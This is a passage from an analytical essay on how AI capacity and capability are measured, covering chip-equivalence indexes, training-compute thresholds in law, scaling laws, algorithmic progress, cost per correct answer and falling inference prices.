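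Both ratios fall within the ranges that SemiAnalysis measured on different tasks, which were about 15 to 100 times for Blackwell chips over H100s and one to three times for large racks over small servers. Such wide ranges are a reason for caution, because no single score can be right for every speed a customer might want.

If the index is right, the number of H100-equivalents can be a very misleading measure of a country's capacity to run agents. If one country had a million H100s and another had 400,000 GB300s, both would have a million H100-equivalents. But by the index, the first would have 40,000 GB300-equivalents and the second would have 400,000, ten times as many.

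The index's effect on the real gap between the United States and China is less clear. US companies can buy Blackwell racks freely and Chinese companies can't, which would widen the gap. But China's many H20s have eight times as much bandwidth per H100-equivalent as an H100, so they should count for more in a measure that includes memory than they do in FLOP/s.

In a follow-up, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with Epoch's sales data and found that the world's capacity for agent tasks had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing speed had grown 2.6-fold. The average capacity per rated operation therefore rose by about 77 per cent.

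Six months earlier, Epoch AI had projected that token capacity for a fixed model would grow only 3.4-fold a year. That projection extended the trends in computing speed and bandwidth, so it left out gains from connecting more chips together. The higher figure covers a single year and is probably due partly to the one-off move to 72-chip racks, so 3.4-fold may still be the better estimate of long-run growth.

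Even a good index of chips does not measure differences in how operators use them. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by WEKA, a data storage seller, and Nebius, a cloud company, on one server with eight B300 chips. With 512 coding sessions active, the chips kept running out of room for stored context, and 60 per cent of their prefill work repeated earlier work. Adding a shared pool of flash storage raised output per chip 3.7-fold. The companies were promoting their own products, but the chips and their ratings were the same before and after.

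### Can one unit fit every design?

Most AI chips now in use store a model's parameters in separate memory stacks beside the processor. Some newer designs don't, and critics of measuring capacity in a single unit argue that neither FLOP/s nor memory bandwidth compares these designs fairly with other chips. Groq's chips store the parameters in on-chip memory, which can deliver 150 TB/s, about 19 times a B200's bandwidth. A total that counts only separate memory stacks would give Groq's chips a bandwidth of zero. Counting the full 150 TB/s would overstate their capacity, because each chip can hold only a small part of a large model, and operators have to link a great many chips to run one.

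Other designs make operations hard to compare. FuriosaAI's processor works on larger blocks of data than an ordinary matrix multiplication does, which lets it do more arithmetic for each byte it fetches. Taalas builds a particular model into a chip's circuits. Such a chip may generate that model's tokens very quickly but be useless for training or for running another model, so its H100-equivalent would be a poor measure of what its owner could do with it.

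The critics also object to forecasting from trends in FLOP/s, because this assumes that chips will keep improving in the same way. A new design may improve suddenly when engineers remove a bottleneck. Cerebras makes wafer-sized processors, and one of its bottlenecks is how many wafers the manufacturer, TSMC, can process and connect. Ordinary AI chips are often limited by how much of their rated speed operators can use. AI tools may also speed up chip design. NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, has said that adapting the company's library of basic circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months, and that an AI tool can now do it overnight.

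The critics propose modelling each type of chip separately. Analysts would record what limits it at three stages (design, manufacturing and deployment), follow the work on removing each limit, and estimate how much performance would rise if that work succeeded. This early proposal hasn't yet produced a forecast to compare with Epoch's. The critics also expect conventional designs to dominate until about 2028, so the trend lines they criticise may remain reasonably accurate until then.

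EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) describes a benchmark that runs agent tasks on chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Cerebras and Tenstorrent. It compares them on cost, speed and accuracy instead of giving a single ranking, because the cheapest chip is seldom the fastest. Buyers can use the results to choose hardware, but can't add them up to get a country's total AI capacity.

The best argument for keeping a crude unit like the H100-equivalent is that it keeps past figures stable. An A100 sold in 2022 will always be 0.32 H100-equivalents, but its value in GB300-equivalents can change whenever customers switch to longer prompts or a different kind of model. Analysts using GB300-equivalents would then have to revise their figures for past years as well as their forecasts.

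Outsiders can also check a count of chips against the seller's figures. Epoch's central estimates total 3.6 million H100s and H200s sold by the end of 2024. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that the company had sold 4 million chips of that generation outside China by October 2025. Both figures can be right only if sales fell sharply in 2025 as customers switched to Blackwell, so Epoch's estimate may be slightly high but is unlikely to be off by a factor of two. Nobody outside the AI companies could check an estimate of the world's token capacity so directly.

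Simple totals also let forecasters spot large changes before they have a detailed model. Epoch AI estimated that supply was growing 3.4-fold a year, compared this with several rough indicators of demand for tokens, which were growing about tenfold a year, and concluded that a shortage was likely. These rates differ so much that a gap would remain even if the unit were considerably wrong.

Regulators also have a reason to prefer a unit they can read off a datasheet. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government issued in January 2025 and abandoned that May, would have limited most countries to a total of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. An exporter could have calculated how much of the quota a shipment used by multiplying the number of chips by the TPP of each. If the quota had been in tokens per second, the exporter and the government would first have had to agree on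 which model the buyer would run.

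## What training compute says about a model's ability

Regulators and forecasters also count the operations used to train a single model, hoping to estimate how capable it is. Heim and Koessler (2024) make the fullest case for this in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that training compute is the best measure available for picking out models that deserve a closer look, because it tends to rise with both ability and risk. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. It is also hard to game, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under a limit usually ends up with a weaker model.

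Training compute also rises with the money spent on training, so a rule that applies only above a high compute limit exempts small companies. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its 16-bit speed would take about 7 million hours to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $14 million at $2 an hour.

Outside estimates of training compute can be rough. Assuming 40 per cent utilisation for Beam would have given a total about three times the true figure and just over the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

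### What a scaling law predicts

The claim that ability rises with compute rests on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They modelled the final loss as

L(N, D) = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

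where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for limited training. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data.

Compute enters through the rule C = 6ND. With a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens, so one penalty falls as the other rises. The loss is lowest where

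αA ÷ N^α = βB ÷ D^β

When training compute C is split optimally between model size and data, model size grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)), and the avoidable part of the loss shrinks in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). Each tenfold increase in compute therefore removes the same fraction of the avoidable loss that remains.

Hoffmann and colleagues used three fitting methods, all of which implied that developers should increase parameters and data in about equal proportion. With ten times the compute, they would train a model about three times as large on about three times as many tokens. For the same increase, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data.

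To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They compared it with Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, but even an exact count of training FLOP would not have shown this difference, because the two models used similar amounts of compute.

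*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that many developers now deliberately train a smaller model for much longer so that it costs less to run. Beam, for example, was trained on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter. This results in a higher loss than the same training FLOP could have achieved.

The formula also becomes less reliable far from the data used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that its predictions got worse as the compute gap grew between the models used for fitting and the models being predicted. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted the formula to 240 of the original data points and got significantly different values for two of the five constants, E and β.

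### From loss to tasks

Training compute predicts task scores less reliably than it predicts loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores rose smoothly as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the rest, scores jumped suddenly, varied erratically, showed no trend, or fell for at least part of the range. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets looked better. A sudden jump may still be a real effect of scale, because some tasks show no progress until models reach a certain size, but a forecaster couldn't have predicted it from smaller models.

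Compute is a better guide to the best score that developers can achieve with a given budget. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected results for thousands of models that developers had refined after pretraining, the main run on large amounts of text. For each of six tests, they drew a curve that 98 per cent of models should fall below at each level of pretraining compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve stood at:

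- 83 per cent on a test of following instructions;
- 56 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in many subjects;
- 54 per cent on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions.

On four of the six tests, a curve fitted to older models held for the next group, with the share of newer models scoring below it within 2 percentage points of the target. In mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve. These checks covered only about three months ahead, so they are weak evidence that a curve would hold for years.

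How much of the variation in scores compute explains also depends on which models are compared. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute explained 32 per cent of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores across all the models, and 45 per cent among those from major developers. For a given developer and release period, ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score from 50 to 69 per cent. But even within a company, after adjusting for release date, models at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute as models at the 90th percentile to reach the same score.

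At the frontier, compute mattered much more. Mertens and colleagues attribute to scale 77 per cent of the performance of the best early model, Llama 2 70B, and 88 per cent of the performance of the best late one, GPT-4.5. They estimate that training compute increased nearly 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, while algorithmic progress shared across the field was worth only a 7.5-fold increase. The 5,000-fold figure depends on an estimate of GPT-4.5's size, which OpenAI hasn't published, but compute would still have contributed much more even if that estimate were far off. Training compute can therefore distinguish frontier models from much smaller ones, but it can't reliably rank two models trained with similar amounts.

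### How the relation drifts

Developers also get more ability from the same number of operations as their methods improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the rate from about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023. They assumed that progress makes each parameter and each token steadily more productive, so a model from year Y performs like a model from a reference year Y₀ with

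N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀)) parameters and D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀)) tokens

They put these quantities into Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and fitted the rates α′ and β′ to the models' results. The compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

That interval is wide enough to matter for a fixed legal threshold. Under the central estimate, the compute needed for a given performance falls about 20-fold over three years, but the ends of the interval imply falls of 6-fold and 256-fold. Other estimates also vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an efficiency gain of 2 to 6 times a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times.

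Ho and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but warned that they had not directly observed a gain that large in their data. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed individual innovations from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

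One change, replacing the LSTM with the transformer, was worth more at larger scales. The LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, and the transformer is the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

A saving like this grows with scale if the two designs improve at different rates. Suppose the LSTM's avoidable loss falls as C^(−p) and the transformer's as C^(−q), where q is larger than p. To match an LSTM trained with C operations, the transformer needs a number of operations proportional to C^(p/q). The saving is proportional to C^(1 − p/q), so it increases as developers use more compute, even without new inventions.

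Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 compute budgets, the first transformers reduced the compute needed 352-fold compared with LSTMs, Hoffmann and colleagues' better balance of parameters and data reduced it 3.7-fold, and the other changes reduced it 2.6-fold. The combined reduction is about 3,360-fold, within a factor of 6.5 of the earlier estimate. The calculation is fragile because their largest model had only 29 million parameters and the result is sensitive to the LSTM's exact slope.

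If gains depend on scale, better algorithms have helped large developers much more than small ones, and a model with little training compute is less likely to catch up with the frontier. Mertens and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, because the compute that major developers needed to score 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years. However, the two studies measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues mostly tested network designs and training methods up to 2023, and judged them by loss. The later models that Mertens and colleagues studied could also benefit from better data, fine-tuning and lessons from larger models, which probably explains much of their gain.

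### Effective compute

Forecasters combine both trends into one number called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithms since a reference date. Ho and colleagues multiplied a million-fold rise in physical compute since 2014 by their 22,000-fold gain from algorithms to get a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5 times from cheaper hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to ten times a year.

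Anthropic and OpenAI have both used effective compute in their safety policies. OpenAI used it to help decide when to test new models for dangerous abilities. Thomas Larsen argues on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, that neither company defined it clearly enough. Anthropic described it as roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements in technique. That description doesn't specify which older techniques form the baseline or at what scale to make the comparison.

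The choice of baseline can determine the measured rate of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The models' algorithms appear to improve by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but show no progress when compared with ordinary dense transformers, because the saving in compute stays at twofold from year to year.

Larsen's other main objection is that effective compute can miss improvements made after pretraining. Researchers often calculate it from loss, but asking a model to reason step by step, or giving it software tools, can make it better at tasks without lowering its loss. Larsen instead proposes thorough safety tests whenever a model's score on a simple benchmark rises by a set amount. A developer could game that rule by making a model do badly on the benchmark, but the same trick works on effective compute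 when researchers use a benchmark to calculate it.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) questions whether it makes sense to multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency. If an algorithm's benefit depends on scale, a tenfold better algorithm isn't equivalent to ten times the compute. In the paper's extreme case, better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. Forecasters who expect AI systems to speed up AI research would then have to allow for a shortage of chips, even if the new algorithms were very good.

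### What a training total leaves out

Even a correct total of training compute leaves out some of what makes a model capable. Epoch AI, in an analysis written with policy staff from Google DeepMind, attributes this to changes in how developers build models. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute. Developers now rely much more on other methods, some of which regulators count only partly or not at all.

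In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the detailed outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance and needed only 3 per cent as much training compute. Suppose a 10-billion-parameter student learns from a 100-billion-parameter teacher over a trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, training the student takes 6 × 10²² FLOP. By the 2N rule, running the teacher over the same text takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than three times as much. If the teacher had trained on 20 trillion tokens, its training total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the European threshold. The student's total would be far below the threshold, since the European Commission doesn't count the teacher's training.

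Estimates of training compute can also leave out work done to prepare the data. Generating synthetic text for Microsoft's phi-4 model took about a quarter as much computation as pretraining it, according to Epoch AI. Developers also use models to filter data, add worked solutions to maths problems and build practice environments for agents, and simple counting rules may miss this computation. Careful data selection can also reduce the amount of training needed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, although the creators of a newer one claimed a tenfold gain.

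Regulators can count the operations used in reinforcement learning, but each one may improve a model more than an operation in pretraining. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models by giving them problems and feedback on their answers. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model probably built on GPT-4o with less than 10 per cent more training compute. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1-high scored 77 per cent. Some of that gain came from letting o1-high run for longer when answering, which training compute doesn't include. Epoch AI also notes that the count typically leaves out reward models, which provide the feedback during training.

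Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much, and never more than about 14 per cent in the large models they knew of. In a study a year later, Heim and his co-authors recommended counting every operation that directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters. By then, DeepSeek had spent about 20 per cent of R1's compute on training after pretraining. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, so it could soon make up most of the total.

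### Legal thresholds

Despite these gaps, the European Union presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this threshold or of learning that it will. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. These duties took effect in August 2025. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

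In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set a higher threshold. It required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to report how they protected the models and what their safety tests had found. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same threshold in SB 53, signed that September, and New York did so in the RAISE Act, signed that December. California's count includes operations used in later fine-tuning.

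Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that rules based on compute thresholds are short-sighted and likely to fail. At the time, no government had justified the threshold it chose, and researchers can't reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Small models also often beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with only 4.5 per cent as many parameters. Hooker recommends a threshold that adjusts automatically to the models released each year, combined with an index of several measures of risk.

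The examples of small models are weaker evidence than they seem because they compare parameter counts rather than FLOP, and a small model may have trained on far more text. These models are also well below the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues found that compute explains less. The objection about prediction is stronger, since Lourie and colleagues later found irregular trends on most of the tasks they examined.

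Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold should be only a first filter. Regulators should use it to choose which models to examine, and tests of those models should then determine what precautions they need. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer loses some time and money on reports and tests. This defence works well for models that are dangerous because they are at the frontier, but less well for a distilled model that never reaches the threshold, unless regulators notice it some other way.

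The defence also doesn't cover proposals to use a threshold as a hard limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting governments stop any training run above a set amount of compute. A mistake would then block a harmless model altogether or let a dangerous one through without further checks.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre asked outside experts how to make the European threshold work. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, which gives their own views rather than the Commission's, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose counting computation that updates the final model's parameters or produces training material specific to that model. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows why the second part matters. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on it took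 only 10¹¹, so counting the training step alone would have missed more than 99 per cent of the computation.

Like the Commission, they would leave out failed experiments. They would also leave out synthetic data that developers could reuse to train other models, even though the Commission counts it and, as they acknowledge, the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data among the things to count. They recommend that developers estimate each total twice, once from the chips used and once from the model's design. Across 23 models, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

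Erben and colleagues advise raising the European threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP because the current level covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They think a threshold works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and suggest reviewing it twice a year. Frequent reviews would be necessary because the largest models' training compute grows about fivefold a year, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that rate, it would grow tenfold, as much as the proposed increase in the threshold, in about 17 months.

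A regulator trying to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability would instead have to lower the threshold over time, because developers need less compute to reach that ability as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* warns that if this continues, a single consumer graphics card might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and no compute threshold could then control it.

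## What a correct answer costs

Training compute is the computation a developer uses before a model answers any questions. Customers then pay for the answers, and many business customers pay by the token. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) describes a study in which economists used data on 380 trillion tokens to find out which companies' share prices rise with AI use. Token counts suit that purpose because the economists only wanted to follow total use over time. But they are a poor guide to how much work the AI did, because one model may need 26 times as many tokens as another to do equally well on the same questions.

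### How many tokens an answer takes

Tokens differ between models partly because each model splits text in its own way, so a word that is one token in one model may be two in another. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) ran several common tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, on one model's answers to the paper's test questions. The token counts differed by at most 10 per cent.

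Prices differ far more. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Mingdeng Du, 2026) includes prices for 318 models on sale in March 2026, which ranged from $0.01 to $150 per million input tokens.

The number of tokens per answer also varies widely. OckBench measures it with 100 maths, 60 programming and 40 science questions, and counts both a model's written reasoning and its final answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its "low" effort setting, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 both scored 75 per cent, but GPT-5.5 used an average of 1,603 tokens per question and Kimi K2.6 used 42,243.

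A 26-fold gap isn't typical, because Du and colleagues dropped questions that nearly all or almost none of their sample models could answer, then kept the ones on which the models' token counts varied most. Even so, differences in how the models split text into tokens could explain very little of the gap.

### Cost-of-pass

To compare models that differ in price, length and accuracy, Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, propose a single figure:

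cost-of-pass = expected cost of one attempt ÷ chance that the attempt succeeds

A model's cost-of-pass is the average cost of getting a correct answer from it. If an attempt costs 2 cents and succeeds a quarter of the time, a correct answer takes four attempts on average, so the cost-of-pass is 8 cents. If the model never succeeds, its cost-of-pass is infinite.

For a whole benchmark, a rough equivalent is the total cost divided by the number of correct answers. The table shows this figure for eight models in OckBench at May 2026 prices. The prices and costs in the last two columns are calculated from Du and colleagues' totals, which leave out the cost of reading the questions.

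| Model (effort setting) | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Price per million output tokens | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (low) | 75.0% | 1,603 | $30 | 6.4 cents |
| Kimi K2.6 | 75.0% | 42,243 | $3.50 | 19.7 cents |
| GPT-5.4 (medium) | 82.0% | 3,177 | $15 | 5.8 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (max) | 82.5% | 83,585 | $0.28 | 2.8 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.5% | 28,582 | $25 | 85 cents |
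| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 7,481 | $25 | 23 cents |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.5% | 116,222 | $0.15 | 8.1 cents |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 67.5% | 26,178 | $2.35 | 9.1 cents |

GPT-5.5's tokens cost almost nine times as much as Kimi K2.6's, but GPT-5.5 used so few that its correct answers cost a third as much. The two models scored equally overall, but GPT-5.5 solved 95 per cent of the programming questions to Kimi's 68, while Kimi solved 79 per cent of the maths questions to GPT-5.5's 65. Even in maths, GPT-5.5's correct answers cost less than half as much as Kimi's.

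A model with cheap tokens can also be less expensive overall, even if it uses many more of them. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4, but each GPT-5.4 token cost about 53 times as much, so DeepSeek's correct answers were half the price. A buyer who compared only token counts would therefore choose wrongly between these two models, as would one who compared only token prices for GPT-5.5 and Kimi.

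Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the cost of a correct answer fell by almost three-quarters while the price per token stayed the same, so an index of token prices would not show the improvement.

OckBench's own score has the opposite weakness, because it treats every model's tokens as equally costly. The score is a model's accuracy in percentage points minus 10 × ln(1 + T ÷ 10,000), where T is the average number of tokens per question. GPT-5.4 scores 79.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash 60.1, even though DeepSeek's correct answers are cheaper. Du and colleagues don't claim that the penalty reflects market prices, and the score still gives some indication of how long users have to wait.

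The average cost of a correct answer can also be much lower than the cost of the last few. At medium effort, GPT-5.5 got 172 of the 200 questions right for $28.20, or 16 cents each. At its highest setting it got 180 right for $79.60, so the eight extra correct answers cost more than $6 each. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) therefore proposes measuring how much accuracy the reasoning tokens add over a baseline without reasoning.

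Erol and colleagues also compare models with people, taking whichever is cheaper for each problem, the model or a human expert who is nearly always right. On problems from AIME 2024, a hard American school maths competition, the average cost was $15.33 with Llama 3.1 8B available and $2.03 with OpenAI's o3-mini. The first figure is high largely because the expert had to solve so many of the problems. Llama was cheaper on two-digit addition, where a correct answer from o1, a reasoning model, cost about 2 cents, 400 times as much as one from Llama.

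Cost-of-pass assumes that attempts are independent and that the user can recognise a correct answer, but neither is always true. Du and colleagues switched off random variation in the models where they could, so GPT-5.5 would mostly repeat its mistakes if asked again. The 6.4 cents for GPT-5.5 is the average cost of a correct answer across a batch, excluding the cost of checking the answers. A particular hard question might never get a correct answer.

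The assumption that users can recognise a correct answer also affects how cost-effective techniques for improving accuracy appear. In majority voting, a model answers the same question several times and the user takes the most common answer. Five votes cost five times as much as one attempt, so they reduce cost-of-pass only if the success rate rises more than fivefold. That can't happen if the model is right more than a fifth of the time on a single attempt. Erol and colleagues found that voting rarely justified its cost, but someone who can't tell which answer is right may still have good reason to pay for voting.

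### Pricing AI in FLOP

In a post quoted in Best Practice AI's *Expert Q&A*, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, imagines the FLOP as an "inference standard of exchange" in place of the gold standard. He adds that, unlike tokens, the FLOP "accounts for AI ability".

The FLOP does capture some differences that the token misses. Larger models do more arithmetic per token and tend to be more capable. A token also takes more arithmetic in a long conversation because of attention, which, according to Epoch AI, adds

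2 × (key length + value length) × context length × heads × layers

operations per token, where heads are the parallel comparisons that the model makes at each layer. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 64 heads, whose keys and values are each 128 numbers long. Its parameters account for 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Attention adds only 0.2 × 10¹¹ with 8,000 tokens of context but 3.4 × 10¹¹ with 128,000, so the same model does about three times as much arithmetic per token in the longer conversation.

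The two Qwen models in the table are a good test of whether FLOP accounts for ability, because they belong to the same family. Qwen3.5-9B has 9 billion parameters. Qwen3.5-397B is a mixture-of-experts model that activates 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters per token. By the 2N rule:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per token | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| FLOP per question | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 0.9 × 10¹⁵ |
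| Accuracy | 21.5% | 67.5% |
| FLOP per correct answer | 9.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |

A customer paying by the FLOP would have paid more than twice as much per question for the smaller model, which was right less than a third as often as the larger one. Counting the FLOPs used for attention would probably widen the gap, since the smaller model's answers were much longer. On this test, then, the FLOP count measured how much computation went into an answer but was a poor guide to ability.

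FLOP doesn't track the seller's costs closely either, because a chip's arithmetic units often sit idle waiting for data from memory while it generates a reply. Prices partly reflect this. GPT-4 launched at $30 per million input tokens, and Epoch AI's weighted average price of $37.50 implies $60 per million output tokens, although input and output tokens take about the same amount of arithmetic.

Customers also couldn't check a bill in FLOP from companies that don't publish the size of their models, though they can at least count the tokens they receive. As algorithms improve, the same number of operations can do more each year, so the value of a long contract priced in FLOP would gradually change.

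### How fast a fixed score gets cheaper

Models get cheaper and better at the same time, so a price trend is most informative when it tracks the price of a fixed level of ability. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) does this for three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a set of mock AIME problems, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real software bugs.

They collected archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025, using the cheapest seller's price for each model. To calculate the price of running a whole benchmark, they multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests. A model that produces long reasoning can therefore count as expensive even if its tokens are cheap. GPQA Diamond had the most data, with 138 prices for 93 models, and SWE-bench Verified had the least, with 21 prices for 19 models.

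They then fitted the equation

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) + β₂ × time

where β₂ shows how the price changes over time for a fixed score. With time in years, the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. The main results use only models that were good value when they appeared, meaning that no earlier model was both cheaper and more accurate.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | 90% confidence interval |
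|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a fall of 5 to 10 times a year. The result for software is very uncertain, and its interval includes a rise in price. The estimates also depend on which models are included. With every model included, prices fell 3.8-fold on GPQA Diamond, 7.0-fold on AIME and 1.6-fold on SWE-bench Verified. The larger figures therefore describe what a customer could save by choosing models carefully, which is more than they would have saved by staying with an average model.

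How fast prices fell also depended on the level of ability. They fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores but only 1.7-fold a year for the lowest.

### Why the best models get dearer

Over the same period, running the best available model on these benchmarks became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year. Both trends can hold because the first is in the price of reaching last year's best score, while the second is in the price of reaching this year's. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of inference falls to a tenth, but a slightly better score requires 100 times as much inference, so the best score costs ten times as much as before.

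Suppose the best model costs $100 to run one year and $300 the next, while the price of achieving the old best score falls from $100 to $20. The new best score then costs 15 times as much as the old one. A customer who needs only the old score saves 80 per cent, while a customer who always wants the best model pays three times as much.

The estimate for the best models is rough, because only five to seven models set records on each benchmark. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

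Some of the apparent progress in ability also comes from higher spending. Among the good-value models, the odds of a correct answer on GPQA Diamond rose about 3.7-fold a year, enough to raise a score from 50 to 79 per cent. When Gundlach and colleagues held the price of running the test constant, the odds only doubled each year, which would raise the score from 50 to 66 per cent. Holding the price constant made much less difference in maths and software. The researchers suggest that developers improved those skills through reinforcement learning, which raises training costs but doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run.

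### Hardware, algorithms and competition

A price can fall because chips get cheaper, models need less computation, or sellers accept smaller profits. Gundlach and colleagues separate these causes using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. They treat the fall in open-model prices as technical progress and any additional fall as the effect of competition. They then divide the technical part by the yearly improvement in hardware and attribute the result to algorithms.

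| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| All three multiplied | 5.3 | 11.7 |

Better algorithms cut the cost of a correct answer by an estimated factor of about three a year on both tests, which is the paper's main result on causes. Competition made a big difference only in maths, and even that estimate is so uncertain that competition may have contributed little.

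The hardware factor of 1.43 (1 ÷ 0.7) comes from assuming that the cost of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30 per cent a year. But the Epoch AI analysis behind the 30 per cent figure is titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, which would make the factor 1.3. The algorithmic factor would then be about 3.5 or 3.6, a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

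The "algorithms" figure is whatever remains after the division, so it includes better training data, distillation and faster serving software as well as new model designs. If sellers passed on some of Blackwell's large lead over the H100 in tokens per dollar, much of that gain also counts as algorithms, because the price of chip performance doesn't reflect it. The threefold figure applies only to good-value models. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model, the algorithmic factor for GPQA Diamond was 0.85, which means no progress.

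Mingdeng Du used a different method to break down the fall in token prices and attributed an even smaller share to hardware, close to zero. This method also attributes to technology whatever the other factors don't explain, so it has some of the same weaknesses.

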